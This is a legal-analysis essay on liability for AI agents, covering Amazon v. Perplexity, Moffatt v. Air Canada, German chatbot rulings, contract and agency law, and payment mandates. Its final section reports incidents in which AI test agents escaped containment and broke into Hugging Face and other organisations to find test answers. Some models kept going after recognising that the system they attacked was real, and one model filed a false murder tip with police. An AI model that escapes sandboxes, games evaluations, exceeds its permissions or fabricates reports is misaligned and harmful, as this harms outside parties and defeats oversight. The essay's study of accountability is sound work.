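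hiQ itself had broken the agreement in its case. Amazon's terms clearly bind its customers, but to sue Perplexity for breaking them, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to them too. If it couldn't, it could claim tortious interference, meaning that Perplexity knowingly led customers to break their contracts. Perplexity could hardly deny knowing about the terms after the letter of October 2025. Wilson Sonsini also list trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case the servers. This claim looks less promising, since California courts generally require some actual harm and an assistant that loads a few pages does little. Another possibility is the federal law against getting around technical protections for copyrighted works, which would make the alleged update of August 2025 relevant again.

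On 21 September, eleven days after the court refused a rehearing, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed statement concerns how those servers interact with Amazon, and Amazon can prove its version, the question of access could reopen, because the ruling applies only to the record before the judges.

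Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's continued access broke the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, but Amazon still managed to block it, so a site can sometimes block an agent that doesn't identify itself. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store login details. Meta says that the details go into secure storage and that the agent can use them without seeing them. If Muse signs in from Meta's own servers, the Comet ruling helps Meta much less than it helps Perplexity.

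### The user's position

If the agent is a tool and the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user needs the authorisation. Smith wanted to protect customers from becoming accomplices to Perplexity, but his reasoning makes them the main actors. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users.

Such a claim would probably fail against an ordinary customer. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted parts for an improper purpose. A customer's own account is not off limits to her. Her defence would be weaker if Amazon had closed the account and her agent then opened another.

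The more realistic danger is breach of contract. Amazon could suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and she might lose access to her order history or a gift card balance. Perplexity decided what Comet's user-agent string would contain, and most users have probably never heard of a user-agent string. Goldman worries that if sites put up more barriers of this kind, people will run into legal trouble unless they check their permission to visit every service. Checking is even less practical with an agent. Dana's assistant might search six airline sites in a minute, each with its own terms, including some she didn't know it would visit.

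Treating the agent as a tool under the CFAA need not determine who is liable when it causes harm. A driver is responsible for how she drives, but the manufacturer may still be liable if the brakes fail. Smith left open a similar division of liability when he declined to say whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims over its assistant's actions.

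## Air Canada: when an agent's words and purchases bind its user

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a Canadian small-claims decision from February 2024 about a chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice. The sum was small and the chatbot could not book anything, but lawyers and legislators cite the case when they discuss companies that blame an AI system for what it said. Agents that make purchases raise a harder question, because the person who has to honour the deal may be a consumer who never wanted it.

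### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

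In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's paraphrase of the argument, though many later accounts attribute it to Air Canada. He ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

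Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not say what a careful airline would have done. Air Canada had told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

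He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Moffatt received compensation for relying on false information. Rivers never held that Air Canada had agreed to a 90-day refund, so the decision does not establish that a chatbot can commit its company to a contract. The airline also cited conditions in its tariff but didn't supply them, so a better-prepared defendant might have had more success. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot was also probably not a language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month.

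### Blaming the AI

California has abolished the defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that no defendant is known to have won with this argument and cites Air Canada as one that tried it.

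The text in the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 1714.46* removes only that defence. It expressly preserves others, which a company in Air Canada's position could use as follows:

- **Causation.** The customer had already bought the ticket before asking the chatbot, so the wrong answer changed nothing.
- **Foreseeability.** No reasonable company would have expected an error of this kind.
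- **Comparative fault.** The vendor that supplied the chatbot, or the customer, was partly to blame.

The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including carelessness in a negligence claim. AB 316 creates no new duty and does not impose strict liability.

The banned argument may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A company that says nobody could have predicted what its model did is offering evidence about foreseeability, but it is also very nearly saying that the AI did it. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared instead that courts would exclude any evidence about how an automated system behaved, even where it was relevant to causation or to someone else's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences remained.

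German courts have reached similar results without a new statute. The closest parallel to Air Canada is the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's May 2026 decision on Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company. Its chatbot had described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery, but they did not hold the specialist title. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the claim appeared nowhere else on the company's website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, prohibited the false claims and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

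A better-known ruling followed on 28 May and concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary described the company as known for dubious practices. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated businesses. The regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction prohibiting most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

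Under German law, a search engine that only lists other people's pages generally does not have to act until someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that Google could not rely on this protection because the summary was its own statement. The text had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges added that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusation.

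Google argued, much as Air Canada had, that people could follow the links and check. The judges replied that the summary read as a complete answer, and that a summary everyone had to verify would be of little use.

This kind of injunction doesn't require proof of fault, so the ruling gives little indication of when Google would owe damages. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was preparing an appeal.

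Giovanni Vetrugno, who teaches private law in Milan, thinks German courts are converging on this view (Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). But on 1 June, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial statements, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by a German law firm, describes the Berlin approach as closer to how such tools work. The Berlin case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings don't directly contradict each other. The disagreement also matters less for a company's own chatbot, because Google can say it is summarising other people's websites, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own refund policy.

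In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, which he sees as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thinks the FTC should apply the laws it already has, and said that "audit trails tell the real story".

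This was a speech, not a rule, and consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. Ferguson's comparison also best fits the easy case, where an agent does what someone told it to do. It is less helpful when an agent disobeys the person it acts for.

### How software makes a contract

American law allowed software to make contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable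 to the person the contract would bind.

UETA was written mostly with simple systems in mind, such as a warehouse program that orders more stock when supplies run low. Its official commentary treats the program as a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. It also anticipates that programs might one day act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

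So Dana cannot escape a purchase just by saying she never saw the checkout page. She could still argue that her assistant's act was not hers because it broke her instructions. But a court that follows the commentary would normally hold the owner of a warehouse program to its order for 1,000 boxes, even if the owner wanted only 100.

Under UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must tell the other side promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from what she received. The seller can't remove this right in its terms.

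The typical case is a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The situation is different if she uses an AI agent, because her own software makes the mistake while dealing with the seller's software. A court could treat her instruction to the agent as part of her dealings with the seller, but that reading is strained. Most seller websites also show the total before payment, which gives the agent an opportunity to correct the order even if it doesn't use it. She could still rely on the general law of mistake, but that usually helps only if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

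### Does agency law fit?

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), like Riedl and Desai's work, uses the law of human agents to analyse AI agents. It identifies many of the same problems, but Kolt is more doubtful that the traditional remedies will work.

Both start from the gaps that any instruction leaves, which the law fills with implied authority when the agent is human. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. Most people would assume that an instruction to buy eggs means at a sensible price, but Riedl and Desai point out that a sensible price is hard to identify just after an outbreak of bird flu. They think training models to follow instructions well also makes them better at filling such gaps. Kolt puts more weight on how much discretion the user hands over, because the usual ways of controlling a human agent may fail with an AI agent.

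Those methods are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. An employer can pay a commission, check expense claims, and sue or dismiss someone who cheats. Kolt argues that these may not work for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. A large part of the problem is that the user has less information than the agent. An agent may have compared forty fares in the time Dana takes to read one, and she sees only its final message.

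Riedl and Desai are concerned that the seller may also lack information, because it may not know whom an agent is buying for. A human agent has a reason to disclose this, since he may otherwise have to pay the price himself, but software has no such reason. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables for resale. If no diner turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and may not be able to find out who was behind the booking.

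Loyalty is harder to monitor than price because a disloyal purchase can look like a good one. An agent can also be disloyal without having a secret deal with a seller. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that prefers a more expensive seller of record players because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that matches values from the model's training. Many people might approve of that choice, but the buyer paid more without having made it. Current training aims to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and an agent could be all three, as ordinarily understood, while making its user overpay.

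Riedl and Desai would add loyalty and disclosure to the aims of training. They think companies have a legal incentive to add them voluntarily, and cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and then won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. Kolt wants new legal and technical infrastructure to make agents' activity visible, assign liability, and take account of people other than the user.

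A court could still apply apparent authority to Dana and an airline without deciding what the software is, but the rules that protect Dana from her own agent depend on her being able to sue it. If courts applied only the agency rules that cover dealings with third parties, users would be bound to sellers and have nobody to claim from.

A court could fill that gap by treating the company behind the software as the legal agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes an employment discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court allowed the claims to proceed on an agency theory, under which Workday could be directly liable along with the employers that used its tool. The ruling came early in an employment case, but the same approach would let Dana argue that the travel-assistant company owed her loyalty and care.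 The company's terms would very likely deny an agency relationship.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace staff with AI just to escape responsibility for mistakes. This is convincing for Air Canada, which chose the chatbot and profited from it. It is less clear for a consumer's assistant, since both Dana and the travel-assistant company arguably deployed it. Schneier also asks whether Visa, which has partnered with OpenAI to build shopping agents, will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer doesn't want.

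### A $640 ticket

Suppose Dana asks the assistant for a round-trip flight to Denver under $400. The search tool lists the outbound and return flights at $320 each, but the model mistakes $320 for the price of the whole trip. It buys a non-refundable $640 ticket on the airline's website with her credit card.

Her best remedy is an airline booking rule that applies whether or not an AI was involved. For bookings made at least a week before departure, US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Most airlines let them cancel. Dana can probably get all her money back if the assistant reports the real price that evening, but if it reports that it found a flight within her budget, she may not notice the real price until her card statement arrives. The rule also might not help her if the assistant used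 an outside booking site.

After 24 hours, Dana's claim against the airline is weak. The airline's system offered a ticket at an ordinary price and received a valid order from her account. UETA treats that as a contract, and if the airline has to show authority, it can point to the login details and card that Dana gave the assistant. The error rule doesn't apply because Dana's own software made the mistake, and the website displayed the total before payment. The general law of mistake doesn't help her much because a $640 ticket to Denver wouldn't alert an airline to the buyer's $400 limit.

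Dana could also ask her card issuer for a refund. It may reverse the charge to keep a customer happy, but her legal right to a refund is narrow. The federal Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability to $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. It defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Because of Dana's limit, the agent had no actual authority to make this purchase, but apparent authority would be enough to defeat her claim. If she takes the flight, she will also have benefited from the purchase.

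Dana might reply that apparent authority requires an agent and that software can't be one. The issuer can then say that no other person used the card, so she used it herself with a tool. She could also dispute the charge as a billing error, which covers goods or services the seller did not deliver as agreed. The airline would answer that it is ready to fly her to Denver on the ticket her assistant ordered.

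A debit card would be worse, because the federal rules on electronic transfers generally don't protect the customer against payments by someone the customer gave the card or access code to, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

That leaves the travel-assistant company, the most natural defendant because its product caused the problem. If its terms or advertising promised that the assistant would respect spending limits, Dana could sue for breach of contract. If the assistant told her before the purchase that the trip cost $320 and she let it go ahead, she would have a claim much like Moffatt's. In California, the company could not defend itself by saying the assistant acted autonomously. It could still argue that the airline's search results were misleading, or that Dana should have read the confirmation email.

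A plain negligence claim would be harder because many American courts don't allow one for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. State consumer protection laws might help if the company exaggerated what its product could do.

The amount is also uncertain. If another suitable flight was available for $390, Dana has lost $250. If no return flight cost less than $600 and she didn't travel, she could claim the full $640 because she would have stayed at home. The company might argue for the measure that Rivers used in Moffatt's case, the price paid minus the market value. She would then get nothing if the ticket was worth $640 on the day, even though she had ruled out paying that price.

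Few people would go to court over $250, so whether Dana gets her money back may depend mostly on the travel company's refund policy.

### What a signed mandate would prove

Several payment companies are trying to reduce such disputes by recording what the customer authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, with more than 60 partners. It relies on mandates, which are records that the customer or seller signs with a cryptographic key so that later changes can be detected.

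If Dana is present, the airline sends a signed offer with the exact flight and price. She reviews and signs it on her phone, which creates a cart mandate. If she wants the assistant to buy while she is asleep, she signs an intent mandate beforehand with conditions such as the destination, dates and maximum price. In both cases, a separate payment mandate can show the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

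The card networks have related schemes. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token for a particular agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, adds signed messages that help a seller distinguish an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. These schemes provide good evidence of which agent paid and with whose card, but an agent's identity alone doesn't show whether Dana wanted a $640 ticket.

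An intent mandate with a $400 maximum would have helped Dana greatly, provided that somebody checked it. A bank or payment service could have declined the charge automatically. If the airline received the mandate and sold the ticket anyway, it could hardly claim that the assistant appeared to have authority to spend $640. The mandate would prove what Dana wanted and also give the airline notice of her limit, which was missing from her arguments about authority and mistake.

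But a signature proves only that someone used Dana's key to approve a particular text. Several disputes would remain.

| Situation | What the signed record would show | What Dana and the companies could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Dana typed "under $400", but the assistant drafted a mandate for $700 and she approved it | She signed a limit of $700 | Whether the screen made the change clear |
| The mandate said $400, and the airline charged $390 plus $70 for a bag | The limit and both charges | Whether the limit included extras |
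| The mandate did not mention refunds | The price was within the limit | Whether she had implicitly allowed a non-refundable ticket |
| The assistant chose a $390 seat that paid it commission over a similar one at $310 | The purchase met every condition | Whether the assistant was disloyal |
| A thief used her unlocked phone | Her key signed the mandate | Whether she approved anything |

The first situation may become the most common, because people will give instructions in ordinary language and a model will convert them into the fields of a mandate. The model can then make its mistake in the mandate instead of in the purchase. If Dana signed such a mandate, she would be worse off than without one, because the airline and the bank could both produce her apparent consent to $700. She would need a record of her original words, which the travel-assistant company probably holds.

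Card network rules, contracts and consumer law, not a technical protocol, determine who bears the loss. A mandate only provides better evidence for applying them. Prompt injection could still cause harm within the limits, for example if a planted instruction steered the assistant to a fraudulent seller that charged $399.

### Senator Warner's bill

Mandates do least to solve the problem of loyalty. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published in June 2026 aims partly to make agents loyal to their users. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a plan for a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents behave like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Warner said that agents "must be accountable to the people they serve".

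The bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act. The name suggests that Warner also wants to limit how far large platforms can shut out other companies' agents, the issue between Amazon and Perplexity.

Ferguson was not discussing Warner's bill, but his remarks amount to an objection to bills like it. He thinks Congress should consider new powers only after existing product liability and consumer protection law has proved inadequate, and he warns against listening only to established companies about how they would like to be regulated. A registry could easily suit those companies. If shops and banks began to reject unregistered agents, a start-up or volunteer project would need approval before it could compete, and a large company could bear the cost of approval much more easily.

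Registration would also reveal little about an agent's loyalty to its user. An official could check who runs the agent and perhaps how its makers tested it, but not whether it passed over a $310 seat because another airline paid commission. To detect that, an investigator would need records of the options the agent saw and the instructions its deployer gave it, and with those records could pursue the company whether or not it was registered. The registry would mainly help a seller or a harmed outsider find the company responsible.

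The case for a fiduciary duty is stronger, because customers can't see the conflict of interest, so competition won't reliably discourage it. But the duty would be awkward to define. A shop's own assistant works for the shop, and customers don't expect it to recommend a rival. A free travel agent might survive only on commission, so a strict ban on conflicts could leave people with agents they have to pay for, or none. Fiduciary law often allows a conflict if the client agrees after full disclosure, but companies could reduce that to a box customers tick without reading. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring an agent that claims to shop for the customer to show, beside its recommendation, any payment from a seller and the cheapest equivalent option it found.

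A duty of loyalty wouldn't settle the dispute over Dana's $640 ticket, because the assistant misread a price and gained nothing from it. She would also need a duty of care and a requirement that the company refund the difference when its agent makes an honest mistake.

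## OpenAI and Hugging Face: harm to outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Unlike Dana, who chose her travel assistant and accepted its terms, Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and did not know about it. The same was true of several other people and companies whose accounts the agents used along the way.

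OpenAI had trained the models, deployed them and given them their goal, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. There is no chain of vendors to trace to establish whose agents they were, but it is unclear whether American law would make OpenAI pay for the damage.

### Two investigations of one attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, flagged the intrusion. Its staff shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model the agent used. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

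The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about one of the company's tests, but staff did not at first connect it to the attack. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. According to OpenAI's later technical report, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

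Hugging Face had contained the attack several days before OpenAI knew that it was the source. Many victims would not have noticed such an attack. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, the first in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had detected anything. It later found a fourth case, from January, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

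### What the agents reached

Hugging Face bore most of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its site, and they downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. If the agents had altered a popular model, the harm could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

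OpenAI's technical report also describes effects on people further away:

- Some Hugging Face users had left login credentials exposed online, 14 of them in one public dataset, and the agents used credentials of this kind to get in. They downloaded a private file from one account and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.
- A customer of the cloud company Modal was running an application that the agents took over and worked from. Modal says that its own platform stayed secure.
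- A customer of a storage service that OpenAI does not name had an account in which the agents kept stolen credentials and other files from 9 to 13 July.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and a few more during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the models only read what was there.

OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate and review the attack. It also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes this as access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. This access was useful because when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2,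 an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers.

But access to a model does not cover the cost of outside specialists or a week's emergency work, and OpenAI did not mention any payment in its public statement. Hugging Face may not want to be paid. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and a good relationship with a large AI company is probably worth more to Hugging Face than a lawsuit. The smaller victims have less to gain from OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the affected services directly, but the person whose account the agents used may still not hear about it.

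### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

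On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

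Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. If the police had received it, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Like the rule about git commands at PocketOS, the list didn't explicitly cover the action that caused the problem, although most people would see that a false murder tip is destructive. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. That explanation doesn't fit the tip very well, because the model had a vague task and a form to fill in, and nothing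 was blocking it.

Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It lasted 81 days, longer than the two months given in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). For the first 72 days, nobody at Anthropic or the police knew about the tip. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had taken no more than three days after identifying break-ins by its models to contact the organisations affected.

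*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

### The problem of intent

A person who deliberately broke into Hugging Face would have committed a crime under the CFAA, and Hugging Face could have sued under the same law. Perplexity successfully argued that only a customer's computer had contacted the site. OpenAI would struggle to use that argument because no customer was involved. Its best defence would be that nobody intended the break-in.

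The part of the CFAA that Amazon relied on covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, partly so that the law would not cover people who enter someone else's system by mistake. Other parts cover damage that a person causes recklessly, or even without fault, but only if that person entered the computer intentionally.

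The agents took many steps that look deliberate, but in Perplexity's case Judge Smith read the word "whoever" in the CFAA to exclude software. OpenAI's staff intended their models to break into computers, but only test machines that OpenAI had provided. That intention was lawful, so a court would have no unlawful intention to transfer to the Hugging Face intrusion. An employee who had watched the agents enter Hugging Face and let them continue would be in a much worse legal position. By OpenAI's account, its staff did not link the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July.

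In one of Anthropic's July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four test runs. The company's web address happened to match the name of a fictional target. The prompt wrongly said that everything was a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in writing that the system was real and carried on. If a human tester had written this in his notes, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent, but here only the model had written it, and Anthropic did not discover the runs until July.

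Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The false tip closely fits this warning. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing that one has none, but no person at Anthropic knew that the tip existed, so apparently nobody committed that crime.

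Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare the problem to medieval English law on animals. As *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains their scheme, a low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, a dangerous one with an owner is like a pit bull, and a dangerous one that nobody controls or answers for is like a wolf. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, in which regulators might struggle to hold anyone accountable.

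OpenAI's agents were closer to escaped pit bulls than to wolves, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing. A wolf would be an agent that paid for its own servers and had no identifiable operator. Under the traditional common law, the owner of a dog known to be dangerous had to pay for the harm it did, even if the owner meant no harm.

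### Is negligence enough?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build". Much of their argument has to depend on negligence law, which does not require intent. Product liability law fits this attack poorly, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never sold.

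Hugging Face would have good evidence of carelessness, and most of it comes from OpenAI's own technical report:

1. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent was reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.
2. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to unexpected activity by agents taking the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
3. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline and added restrictions.
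4. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents were on the internet again the next day.

A court could well find that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. OpenAI had asked highly capable models to attack computers, had switched off the safeguards that its products normally have, and had already seen agents get past its controls. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Testing a model without safeguards is common and often necessary to find out what it can do, but as Anthropic wrote after its own incidents, it is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". OpenAI can reply that it had isolated the models and that they got out through previously unknown flaws. That argument might persuade a court if the escape had been the first sign of trouble.

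Hugging Face would find it harder to prove a loss that negligence law covers. American courts generally impose no duty to avoid carelessly causing strangers purely financial loss, and Hugging Face's losses were largely of this kind, such as the cost of staff time and outside specialists. It could argue that the agents damaged its property by forcing it to rebuild its servers, but courts disagree about whether harm to data or software counts as property damage.

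The CFAA would suit these costs much better, because its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems. But it requires intent, and Congress expressly ruled out claims under it for negligently designed software, so it probably does not cover OpenAI's conduct. The law that does cover that conduct may not cover Hugging Face's costs.

Hugging Face may have a third option, a claim for breach of contract, because OpenAI was already its customer. Such a claim usually requires neither intent nor carelessness, but Hugging Face would have to show that its terms applied to what the agents did through other people's accounts. The Modal customer probably had no contract with OpenAI that covered the attack, and the person whose storage account the agents used may have suffered no measurable loss.

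Bessent's position is strongest for accidents that injure someone or wreck equipment, where negligence law is well established. Weil's concern is more persuasive for the false tip and for ordinary intrusions, where the victim mostly loses time and money. Members of Congress have proposed bills to change the liability rules, including one that would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care.

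### Who has to tell the victims?

A victim can't use any of these claims without knowing what happened. Every US state has a law that requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, but these laws cover particular kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a social security number, and they place the duty on the company that held the data. If the agents had taken such information from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify its users, but these laws would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face anything. They also wouldn't normally cover stolen source code or a false tip.

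The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that deals with AI companies, tried to fill this gap on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the misuse of government systems. The Force said all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It expected Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed, and it called all of this "not optional".

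The demand for repair goes further than negligence law because it does not require proof that the company was careless. But a statement from officials does not by itself create a legal duty, and Curi and colleagues note that the Force specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The Force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, and such memoranda are often not legally binding. The FTC might try to enforce the demand through its own powers, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Force and had argued two weeks earlier for using existing consumer law.

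Prompt disclosure would have made less difference in these cases than the Force's statement suggests.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the outside party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Claude's break-ins at three organisations | From April | By 24 July | From 27 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
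| Visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

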